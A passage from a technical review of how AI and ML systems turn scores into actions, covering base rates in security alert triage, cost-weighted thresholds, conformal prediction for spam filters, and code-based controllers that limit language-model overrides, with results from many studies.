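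The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. In ALERT-BENCH, 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans, which probe a system for weaknesses. Scans also made up nearly all the failed attempts at the supercomputing centre. If a centre wanted to escalate every attempt, 27% of its alerts would be positive and AIDA's precision would be about 97%, but few centres have time to escalate them all. The commercial centre described in *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. Yang, Chen and colleagues recommend separating attempts from successful attacks in tests and using attack shares as low as 0.01%.

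### A base rate for each detection rule

An overall base rate hides large differences between rules. The alerts in ALERT-BENCH break down like this:

| What the rule detects | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| General intrusion event | 0 | 275 |
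| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two web server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated only alerts from these rules would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both measures without reading any records. A high score on this sample is therefore weak evidence that an agent investigates well.

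The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one way, because choosing those two rules requires knowing which alerts were attacks. It also doesn't show that the same rules would work elsewhere. Broken links and mistyped addresses cause web server errors on any busy website, and another attack might trigger different rules. In a second scenario with other kinds of attack, AIDA used the same instructions and caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, while escalating 2 of 317 harmless ones. On the first sample, however, it caught only one of the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning. Both sets are too small to show how well it detects less obvious attacks.

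A centre with good records could give its agent a base rate for each rule, which is the share of the rule's past alerts that came from attacks. The agent can treat this rate like a calibrated score for the rule's next alert and update it with what it finds when it investigates. If the encrypted-connection rule kept its 3-to-273 record, the odds that a new alert came from an attack would start at 1 to 91. Evidence 50 times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity would raise the probability of an attack to 35%.

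Most rules have too little history to show that their attack rate is very low. If a rule has produced n harmless alerts and no attacks, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 433 harmless email logins, that is 0.7%. Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless alerts in a row. Teuwen and Zambon examined about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days. About 80% of the rules that fired did so less than once a day, so even if such a rule produced no attacks in the whole period, its true rate could still be 0.8%.

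New rules have no history, but rules at most a week old helped detect 7 of the 42 incidents, and 4 of those would have gone undetected without them. One solution is to start every rule with an imaginary record, such as one attack in 100 alerts, and add real outcomes as they arrive. The estimated attack rate starts at 1% and falls to 0.1% after 900 harmless alerts.

A low base rate can also become self-confirming. If an agent closes a rule's alerts because they have always been harmless, and no one checks the closed alerts, the record will show no attacks even after they begin. People already make similar lasting decisions when they add exclusions, which stop a noisy rule from firing in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that, over nine years, the maintainers of a large public collection of rules added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that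 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for detecting a particular attack technique.

### Weighting missed attacks against false alarms

SIR-Bench combines an agent's detection rate and its rejection rate, the share of harmless cases it dismisses, into one score:

score = 10 / (9 / detection rate + 1 / rejection rate)

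The score gives detection nine times the weight of rejection, and Amazon's agent got 0.942. (The formula printed in *SIR-Bench* reverses the weights and would give about 0.75.) Begimher and colleagues give two reasons for favouring detection. Only the first concerns the harm mistakes do, which is greater for a missed attack than for a false alarm. The second is that a wrong dismissal is more likely to mean that the agent invented something or investigated superficially.

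Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so the score would be the same at a base rate of 60% or 0.01%, even though the cost of using the agent would be very different. If a missed attack really did cost as much as nine false alarms, the agent's mistakes on the benchmark would cost as much as 14 × 9 + 85 = 211 false alarms, while closing every case would cost as much as 4,275. With 100 attacks in 100,000 alerts, the agent's mistakes would cost about 26,600, while closing everything would cost only 900. At that base rate, the agent would be worth using only if a missed attack cost more than about 270 false alarms. For AIDA, the figure is about 12. A serious breach could easily cost more than 270 false alarms, but each company has to estimate that cost for itself.

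### A daily limit on false positives

Because analysts have limited time, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) mainly measures the share of attacks that a system finds before it exceeds ten false positives a day. The more harmless alerts there are, the lower the false positive rate must be to stay within that limit. With 13,800 alerts a day, almost all harmless, the rate would have to be 0.07%, about a sixteenth of AIDA's.

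The experiments used a simulated company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Ordinary programs combined the detectors' signals into a risk score for each person or machine. These scores rank alerts but aren't calibrated probabilities. A language model then reviewed the alerts, which in one run cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, Gemini 4 left 12 without any alert and a smaller Gemini model left 17.

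The results improved when a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close, though the detectors also supplied better-targeted alerts. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. Of the 127 attacks it detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but it lost none of the other 25 attacks because every attack with a closed alert had also triggered another alert that stayed open. Counting missed alerts, as ALERT-BENCH does, can therefore exaggerate the number of missed attacks.

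In three new simulated periods, the model lost four attacks and the system found 57% of the attacks. It found only 17% of attacks from the types that Canale had set aside while tuning the rules. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would face. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detection methods found staged attacks only once, even when allowed up to 100 false positives a day.

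Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that implied a threshold for closing alerts. Closing an alert scored 1 point if it was harmless and −1 if it was an attack. Sending an alert for review scored 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 if it was harmless. If p is the probability of an attack, closing scores 1 − 2p on average and review scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher when p is below 0.4. Under this reward, a missed attack was only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review.

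Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% across six training runs. The reward may explain the increase, but a run with a five-fold penalty for closing attacks still closed 70%. The trained models also stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because their first training examples all used that figure. The policy's confidence requirement therefore never stopped them from closing an alert.

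## Designs that keep the decision rule outside the language model

An engineer can put the decision rule in ordinary code instead of training a language model to apply a threshold. The narrow model supplies a score, and the code corrects it and looks up the action. The language model gathers the inputs, handles cases that the rule doesn't cover and explains the result.

### A table from scores to actions

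With the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed fraud and 0.4 for a review, the cheapest actions are:

| Corrected probability of fraud | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Release the payment |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | Send it to a person |
| Above 0.60 | Block the payment |

The whole decision takes a few lines:

```
score, version = fraud_model(payment)

if score is missing, 0 or 1, or version != table_version:
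    return REVIEW

odds = score / (1 - score)
odds = odds * live_fraud_odds / calibration_fraud_odds
p = odds / (1 + odds)

if p < 0.10:   return RELEASE
if p <= 0.60:  return REVIEW
return BLOCK
```

In the earlier example, where the correction lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.075, the program releases the payment. The language model can't omit the correction or apply it twice, because it doesn't do the calculation.

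*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) argues that this separation also makes failures easier to trace. In one experiment, a language model scheduled meetings from requests that lacked up to four required details. In one version, the model chose between asking a question and creating the event, all within a single prompt. In the other, the model judged only whether the request was complete, and code chose the action. When all four details were missing, a small Granite 4 model from IBM succeeded in 10% of runs with the single prompt and 100% when code chose the action.

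With Llama 3 8B, the explicit version succeeded only 75% of the time when one detail was missing. In the logged failures, the model correctly identified the meeting's duration as missing and the code correctly triggered a question, but the component that wrote the question produced one about the start time. Restricting that component to the missing details raised success to 100%.

Writing the policy into the prompt wasn't always enough. In the hardest version of a task about identifying a person in a database, the prompt-only system succeeded 35% of the time whether or not the prompt included the policy, compared with 100% when code applied the policy. The models tested were very small, and a stronger one might follow a written policy much better.

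### Extraction plus a calculator

Medical risk scores suit this division of labour, as the test of the SCORE2 spreadsheet on invented case notes showed. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the real records of 255 patients at a German heart centre. Specialists wrote instructions for finding each input, a language model extracted the inputs, and code computed three scores, for the risks of stroke, major bleeding and death after heart surgery.

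The results in the table are averages over the three scores and, where a language model was involved, over six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement is measured against an expert panel's risk categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieved medical literature, language model and calculator | 0.39 | 1.85 |
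| Specialists' instructions, language model and calculator | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Scores documented by the treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The calculator helped most with the surgical score, which uses a logistic formula. Without it, five of the six models gave a total that matched their own inputs in at most 15.8% of cases. For the stroke score, which only adds up points, the totals matched more than 97% of the time.

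The setup in the second row of the table also used a calculator, yet its agreement was only 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the specialists' instructions. The bleeding score, for example, counts high blood pressure only if the systolic reading is above 160, but models working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. The specialists also instructed the models to infer diabetes from a recent blood sugar test if the notes didn't mention the diagnosis. Such instructions take expert time to write and may suit one hospital's record-keeping better than another's. The physicians' scores came from routine work, so they don't show how well physicians could do with time and care.

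A calculator can apply a rule correctly and still produce a wrong score if the language model gives it wrong inputs. If a score has ten inputs and the model extracts each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, at least one input will be wrong for about 40% of patients, even though the arithmetic is correct and the log looks orderly. One safeguard is to make the model quote its evidence. *Unknown is not normal* (Zúñiga, 2026) describes a system in which code rejects any extracted value whose supporting quote doesn't appear word for word in the notes. This catches invented quotes, but not real sentences that the model has misread.

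Missing information is a subtler source of error. The experts in Roeschl and colleagues' study assumed that missing laboratory values were normal, so the study couldn't show whether this assumption caused harm. Vera Zúñiga measured that harm on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. The language model marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and code calculated every score that was still possible. The system then asked a simulated clinician only about findings that could change the risk category.

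For example, the HEART score for chest pain counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If a patient has 2 points and a blood test with an unknown result could add up to 2 more, the total could fall in either category, so the system requests the test. If the patient has 0 points, the test can't change the category, so the system doesn't request it.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 extracting the findings, this method chose the right category in 99.4% of cases and asked an average of 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every missing finding was equally accurate but took 1.78 questions per case. Treating missing findings as normal reduced accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in a category that was too low.

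A Claude Opus 5.5 agent that handled the whole task was as accurate as the coded method (99.6%), although 9.5% of its questions were irrelevant. When the simulated clinician was sometimes wrong or unable to answer, the agent was less accurate than the coded method (83.5% against 87.0%). On messy notes it was more accurate (99.8% against 98.6%), because it read them better than Haiku did. The case for code is that it never settled on a category too early and needed only a model that could read. A local model with nine billion parameters did as well as perfect extraction.

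A fraud orchestrator could use the same method to decide which lookups are worth making. If a missing account history could only move the probability of fraud to somewhere between 0.03 and 0.08, the action would be the same with or without it.

### Language models that only explain

Some systems use the language model only after another model has made the prediction. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) trained ten conventional models on 197 patients to predict poor pain control after abdominal surgery. The language model received the patient's details, the predicted probability and the contribution of each input, and turned them into a short explanation. Its instructions prohibited new diagnoses, treatment recommendations and claims about causes. The researchers also checked every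 explanation against the numbers by hand, which would not be practical for a system that handles thousands of payments a day.

This arrangement stops the language model from changing the probability, but even a faithful explanation can make a fragile prediction sound solid to the doctor who reads it. The main outcome combined severe pain at 24 hours with the use of extra painkillers. When the researchers counted only severe pain, the AUC of one leading model fell from 0.799 to 0.566, and the ranking of the most important inputs was almost unrelated to the original. A fluent explanation of why a patient is at risk would not show how much the results depend on the definition of the outcome.

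An explanation can't influence a choice if the system writes it after the choice is made. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model proposes treatments, a separate numerical model scores them, and a fixed rule picks one. Only then does the system write its explanation. The language model still has some control over the outcome, because the rule can choose only from the treatments that the language model proposed.

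### Small trained models that decide when to act

Proactive assistants watch a user's activity and offer help without being asked. Many use a language model to decide when to interrupt. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model in this decision with a small neural network that represents the user's files, applications and recent actions as a graph. The network estimates the probability that help is needed and picks out the most relevant items. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model writes the suggestion.

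The network achieved an AUC of 0.738 at recognising events that required help, compared with 0.668 for the best language model trigger. It took 11 milliseconds per event, while the language models took 40 to 3,927. The only language models tested were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so much stronger models might rank events better, while using more compute.

The network's probabilities were still poor, differing from the observed rates by an average of 0.334, compared with 0.592 to 0.657 for the language models. A simple logistic regression had a smaller average difference, 0.201, but was no better than chance at ranking the events where any suggestion would be unwelcome.

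A change in the base rate probably explains part of the network's overconfidence. In its training data, 88% of events were labelled as needing help, compared with about 34% in the calibration test. Temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every prediction by the same number (here about 3.27), reduced the average gap only from 0.336 to 0.227. Correcting for a new base rate requires adding a constant to the log odds, which temperature scaling can't do. Temperature scaling also can't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, where the log odds are zero.

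The threshold carried over well from one language model to another. Liu and colleagues found the threshold that gave the highest F1 with four language models, then used it with a fifth. On average, F1 was only 0.4 points lower than with a threshold tuned for the fifth model. By contrast, the implicit thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured varied widely between models. When a separate component makes the decision, a company can replace the language model without changing how often the system acts. But Liu and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise F1, so the thresholds don't account for how disruptive it is to interrupt someone.

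Across 14 language models, the complete system raised F1 by an average of 16.7 points. Better timing accounts for only a small part of this gain. F1 fell by 3.2 points when the researchers removed only the trigger, and by 8.6 points when they kept the trigger but replaced the list of relevant items with random ones.

### A threshold that limits false positives

Sometimes a company can't put a price on each mistake but knows how many false alarms it can handle. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use conformal prediction to set a threshold for this purpose. Their example is an email filter with a limit of 1% on the share of legitimate emails it flags:

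1. Freeze the model that scores the emails, including its prompt.
2. Score 2,000 legitimate emails that played no part in training.
3. For each new email, count how many of the 2,000 have a score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by 2,001. The result is called a p-value.
4. Flag the email if its p-value is 0.01 or less, which means that no more than 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score as high.

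If new legitimate emails are exchangeable with the 2,000, each has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. The method needs at least 99 legitimate emails because, with fewer, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01 and the filter can never flag anything. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000.

The p-value also determines the action. The system clears emails with p-values above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest. Staff can reverse a block.

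The researchers compared this method with a threshold chosen in the usual way on a validation set. They used three scorers. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task, and only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The unwanted emails were a mix of phishing and spam.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Usual threshold: false positives | Usual threshold: unwanted emails caught | ConformalGuard: false positives | ConformalGuard: unwanted emails caught |
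|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Recalibrating Claude's scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression left the false positive rate at 4.0%. Claude gave only 11 different scores, such as 0.85 and 0.9, and recalibration can't separate emails that share a score. Suppose that 0.5% of legitimate emails score 0.9 or higher and another 3% score exactly 0.85. A threshold can then flag 0.5% or 3.5% of legitimate emails, but nothing in between, even if recalibration changes 0.85 to 0.60.

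ConformalGuard can't separate emails with the same score either. It stays within the limit by leaving the whole group unflagged, so it catches fewer unwanted emails. Finer scores address the underlying problem. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o raised the number of distinct scores to 105 and the share of unwanted emails caught to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

If 2% of emails are unwanted, moving Claude to the stricter threshold avoids about 314 false alarms per 10,000 emails but misses about 13 more unwanted ones. The stricter threshold is therefore worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate. With BERT, 78% of flags would be correct if 2% of emails were unwanted, but only about 14% if 0.1% were.

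Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied yes-or-no decisions in content moderation, safety and document ranking. Simple ways of choosing a threshold exceeded the target error rate in about half of the settings, while a method with a statistical guarantee exceeded it in 7.8% of them.

ConformalGuard's guarantee can fail when the source of the data changes. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron, an energy company, and tested it on those from SpamAssassin, a public collection. The false positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the 1% limit. When they swapped the two sources, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. In the worst case, the limit rises by the full size of the change. If 3% of legitimate emails start coming from a new source, up to 4% of all legitimate emails could be flagged. An explicit rule doesn't protect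 against out-of-date calibration data, because the code keeps applying the old threshold.

### Context that the score leaves out

A fixed table also ignores anything that the narrow model didn't use. One solution is to have a language model suggest new rules in advance instead of judging each case as it arrives. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with fraud detectors at eBay in *Patching the Blind Spots*. They gave three language models a summary of the detector and the inputs it underweighted, then asked what kinds of fraud it would miss. One model suggested looking for repeated failed payments to the same address in a certain group of buyers, because criminals test stolen cards this way.

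Code then tested each rule on past payments and discarded any that didn't pick out a higher than usual share of fraud. The remaining rules adjust the detector's score:

adjusted log odds = original log odds + sum of log(lift) for every rule that applies

The lift is how many times more common fraud is among payments that match the rule than among others with similar scores. The system converts the adjusted score back to the detector's usual scale, so the existing threshold still works, and switching off the rules restores the original scores. The adjusted score ranks payments better, but it is not a calibrated probability that the cost formula can use directly, because the adjustment starts from the original score's rank among past payments rather than from a probability of fraud.

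Qu and colleagues set up the rules with one month of data from an older eBay detector, then tested them by replaying the next seven months. At the strictest thresholds, precision rose by an average of 5.64 percentage points for the same share of fraud caught, but at lower thresholds the adjusted scores did slightly worse than the originals. The system has never run on live payments, and the researchers didn't compare it with ordinary software that searches for rules. It also covers only patterns in recorded data, so a customer's phone call explaining an unusual purchase would still have no effect.

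### Limits on overrides

An orchestrator can take such a call into account if it is allowed to overrule the table, but unrestricted overrides restore the discretion that the table removed. Sharma's agent was usually wrong when it departed from a fixed threshold. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that people also usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

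Some evidence supports overrides, at least when a second person must approve them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

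Code can enforce a similar limit on a language model. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested this on invented planning tasks with seven choices each. The best choice was the one with the greatest overall benefit among those that met a fixed requirement, such as a budget. A language model reviewed a proposed choice and could recommend another. Its recommendation always took effect under the broad rule, but under the narrow rule it took effect only if code confirmed figures from the model showing that the proposal broke the requirement and the replacement met it.

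The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B. In one set of 96 tasks where the proposal was already the best choice, each model replaced it with a worse one 85 times under the broad rule. The narrow rule blocked all of these changes. When the proposal broke the requirement, the two rules led to the best choice equally often.

The narrow rule also blocks useful changes. In a second set of tasks on choosing public projects, some proposals met the requirements but weren't the best available. In these cases, the broad rule led to the best choice more often than the narrow rule, by 51 percentage points with Qwen as the reviewer and 87.5 with Mistral. With Qwen, the narrow rule would give better overall results on proposals that met the requirements only if more than 46% of them were already the best choice. With Mistral, the threshold is 68%. Narrow overrides therefore make the most sense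 when the original rule is usually right.

Giving the reviewer an explicit option to keep the proposal was not a reliable substitute. With that option, Qwen kept all 48 of the best proposals, but Mistral replaced all of them. Neither model chose the option to escalate.

For payments, a narrow override could let the orchestrator change the table's action only by citing a fact that code can check, such as a wrong amount in the detector's input. It could also let the orchestrator send any payment to a person but never release or block one against the table. With the costs used above, a needless review costs 0.4 and releasing a fraudulent payment costs 4. When its reasoning cast doubt on the score, Sharma's agent could then have sent the payment to a person instead of releasing it. The company would still need to cap the number of extra reviews. It would also need to choose the acceptable reasons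 carefully because, as Ali points out, a check built on an incomplete requirement will reliably enforce the wrong goal.

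## Controllers that update beliefs and compute the best action

A table that maps scores to actions works well when one detector scores each case once. When several tools can check the same case, the system also has to combine their results, choose which tool to call next and decide when to stop. A controller, here an ordinary program, can do this by keeping a belief state, which is a set of explicit probabilities for the facts its decision depends on, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. After each tool result, it updates the probabilities and computes which action has the lowest expected loss.

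Papamarkou and colleagues propose this design for systems built around language models. The language model and other tools supply evidence, while the controller updates beliefs and chooses the action, so the language model doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule itself. They argue for the design with worked examples and report no experiments.

### Tool results as evidence

One example is a software outage with three possible causes: a memory leak, a clash between two operations running at the same time, or a change in an outside service. The controller starts with a probability for each cause. One agent reads the logs, another reviews recent code changes, and the controller updates the probabilities after each message. If the cause is still unclear, the controller can ask another agent, run a diagnostic tool or call a person.

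After a message z from tool i, the probability of each possible answer y changes like this:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × P(z | y)^αᵢ

P(z | y) is how often the tool sends this message when y is true, and αᵢ is a reliability exponent for the tool. The sign ∝ means that the controller rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two possible answers, such as fraudulent and legitimate, the odds form is simpler:

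new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update, an exponent of 0 ignores the tool, and values in between weaken its evidence.

A detector's error rates give its likelihood ratio directly. The ratio is harder to get for free text, because no one can list every summary that a language model might write about a log. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest training a separate model on past messages and their outcomes to predict the outcome from a new message. The controller then divides that prediction by the base rate, as it must with a calibrated score, to leave only the evidence from the message.

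### Flags that repeat each other

Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a payment detector and a device detector both flag the same payment. Each detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. The probability of fraud depends on how much evidence the device flag adds to the payment flag. The last column uses the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed fraud and 0.4 for a review.

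| What the device flag adds | Its exponent | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 1 | 324 | 77% | Block |
| Partly new evidence | 0.5 | 76 | 44% | Review |
| Nothing, because it repeats the payment flag | 0 | 18 | 15% | Review |

Independence here means that a flag from one detector doesn't make a flag from the other more likely, either among fraudulent payments or among legitimate ones. If the controller wrongly assumes independence, it will block a payment that has a 15% chance of being fraudulent. Blocking it costs 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for a review. Repeated calls are even more misleading, because a program that called the payment detector three times and counted each identical flag as new evidence would compute a 98% probability of fraud.

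Overlap is common because tools often share training data, inputs or an underlying language model. The Danish physicians made the same mistake when they counted a dipstick result that the AI had already used.

Choosing the exponents is the difficult part. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest basing them on each tool's track record, measured by log loss, which penalizes a tool for giving low probabilities to what actually happened. A tool with a total log loss of L on past tasks gets a weight proportional to e^(−βL), where β sets how sharply the weight falls as L grows. The controller scales the weights to add up to 1, then multiplies them by a chosen maximum.

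This method reduces the influence of inaccurate tools, but it doesn't detect overlap between them. Two equally accurate detectors get equal exponents whether they are independent or exact copies. With a maximum of 1, each gets an exponent of 0.5, and two flags give a 15% probability of fraud, which is correct only for copies. With a maximum of 2, each gets an exponent of 1, and the probability is 77%, which is correct only for independent detectors.

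The controller therefore needs separate information about how the tools overlap. Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest tuning the exponents on held-out tasks or modelling the dependence directly. With enough labelled payments, a company can count how often the device detector flags payments that the payment detector has already flagged. If it flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 21% of the legitimate ones, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.21 = 4.3, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5.

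### When another tool call is worth its cost

The controller should gather more evidence only when the expected gain, called the value of information, exceeds the cost of gathering it. To calculate this value, the controller finds the best action for each result the tool could return, then compares the average loss from those actions with the loss from acting now.

Take a payment that the payment detector has flagged and the device detector hasn't yet examined. It has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, so the cheapest action is a review, at 0.40. If the device detector provides independent evidence, there are two possibilities:

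| Device detector's result | Chance of this result | Probability of fraud afterwards | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 18% | 77% | Block | 0.23 |
| Clear | 82% | 2% | Release | 0.08 |

The average cost after the call is about 0.10, so the call is worth making if it costs less than 0.30. Most of the gain comes from avoiding reviews of payments that the device detector clears.

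A call has no value if its result can't change the action, as with the account lookup in the previous section. Calling the device detector has no value if it only repeats the payment detector's result. It also has no value once the payment detector has cleared a payment, because even a device flag would raise the probability of fraud to only 2%.

Planning over every possible sequence of calls quickly requires too much computation, so Papamarkou and colleagues accept approximations such as planning only one call ahead. This can miss evidence that is useful only in combination, such as two weak tests that would change the action only if they agreed.

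An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to ask its user a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Value of Information*) weighed the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without tuning, it matched or beat the best baselines tuned by hand for each task.

Language models can sometimes judge this for themselves. In *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026), agents bought evidence from sources with different prices and often stopped after a small amount of useful evidence. They struggled most to judge when they had enough to answer.

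### Mozilla's test failures

*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments with such controllers. Vatsa and Eiers observe that an agent doing routine work keeps meeting the same situations in different words. Their method uses simple rules to sort past conversations into a limited set of states, then estimates how often each action leads to each outcome and what it costs. A standard algorithm finds the best action for every state. A controller carries out these actions, and the language model handles anything the states don't cover. They call the combination a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman, whose equation defines the best action in each state.

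One of their experiments used failed software tests at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A failure can be a regression, where a new change broke something, or an intermittent fault unrelated to the change. A narrow model (a logistic regression based on the test's history and the change itself) provides the starting probability that the failure is a regression. The controller can then rerun the test or have a language model read the error messages. It finishes by marking the failure as intermittent, backing out the change or escalating to a developer.

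Marking a real regression as intermittent costs two hours of a developer's time, backing out a harmless change costs one hour, and escalation always costs 15 minutes. If b is the probability of a regression, the final actions compare like this:

| Action | Expected cost in hours | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as intermittent | 2b | b is below 0.125 |
| Escalate | 0.25 | b is between 0.125 and 0.75 |
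| Back out the change | 1 − b | b is above 0.75 |

Vatsa and Eiers prove that an error in b does no harm at this stage unless it moves the estimate across a threshold. An estimate of 0.3 leads to escalation, which is still the right choice if the true probability is 0.5. An estimate of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7 leads the controller to back out the change, with an expected loss of 18 minutes instead of 15. A company should therefore focus on getting probabilities right near the thresholds.

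The uncalibrated controller made this kind of error. In the validation data, 72% of the failures to which it gave the highest probabilities (51 of 71) were real regressions, just below the 75% needed to justify backing out a change. Calibrating the weight of each piece of evidence reduced the average cost on test failures from $16.18 to $14.16. Backing out at 72% wastes only about two minutes per case, so the calibration probably fixed other errors too.

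Reruns are another example of overlapping evidence. A test that often fails at random will probably fail again even if the change is harmless, so a second failure is weaker evidence against the change than it would be for a reliable test. The controller accounts for this by estimating how often each test fails at random. A simpler version, which treated reruns as independent and used one random failure rate for a whole group of tests, cost $14.98 per failure. Because the two versions differ in more than one way, their difference in cost doesn't isolate the effect of accounting for overlap.

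The next table compares several methods on the 169 failures for which Mozilla's records contained every rerun result the methods needed. Escalating all of them would have cost about $16.11 per failure.

| Method | Cost per failure |
|---|---|
| Rerun once, then escalate | $13.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prices and probabilities | $13.23 |
| Controller that plans two steps ahead | $14.16 |
| Controller that never pays for information | $16.49 |
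| Controller that treats the likelier explanation as certain | $32.79 |

Ignoring uncertainty was very expensive, and ignoring the value of a rerun removed any advantage over escalating everything. But the full controller didn't beat a one-sentence rule. Its true average cost could plausibly be anywhere from $1.32 lower than the rule's to $3.22 higher. Qwen probably matched the rule because it behaved much like it. On a separate sample, Qwen began with a rerun in 612 of 631 cases.

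The 169 failures aren't typical, because Mozilla had already rerun each at least twice. On the full set of 1,173 failures, with simulated results for the missing reruns, the controller was cheaper than both the rule and Qwen. Simulated results are weaker evidence because the simulator can share the controller's assumptions. For example, the uncalibrated version was the most expensive of the four planning controllers on real results, but the cheapest in a simulator that shared its model of how tests fail.

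### Telling a model the policy or executing it

A company could also write the calculated policy into the language model's prompt. Vatsa and Eiers compared this with a controller on 114 simulated support conversations, in which a language model played a customer who couldn't send picture messages. Each phone had one or more faults, such as airplane mode left on, and the agent had to work through a list of checks until the messages went through.

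| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the policy as a checklist | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the checklist and the exact wording of every message | 99 | 19.4 |
| Qwen with the checklist and extended reasoning | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller without a language model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller with Qwen | 102 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 111 | 17.0 |
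| Controller with Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 0.6 |

A plain checklist closed about half of the gap between Qwen alone and Qwen with the controller. A fuller prompt or extended reasoning closed nearly all of it, but Qwen still had to make a decision on every turn. The controller therefore saved many model calls even where it didn't improve accuracy.

The controller helped mainly because it works through every check and blocks early hand-offs to a person, asking the model to try again up to three times. Without the controller, Qwen failed 83 tasks, and in 76 of them it handed the customer over while useful checks remained. Better planning doesn't explain the controller's success. The calculated policy ordered the checks by how likely each was to find a fault per turn of the conversation, but the controller and Qwen still solved 103 tasks with the order from the ordinary troubleshooting guide and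 97 with a random order. The result is good evidence for executing a policy in code, but little evidence about the value of optimising one.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared four ways of using a record of which steps in a project were finished, blocked or cancelled. With Qwen3-235B and no extended reasoning, the agent completed 38% of projects correctly when it had only the conversation so far and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. It completed 84% when a program told it what to do on each turn, and 98% when the program also blocked forbidden actions. In one case without blocking, the agent noted that a step was marked as done on the checklist, then booked it again.

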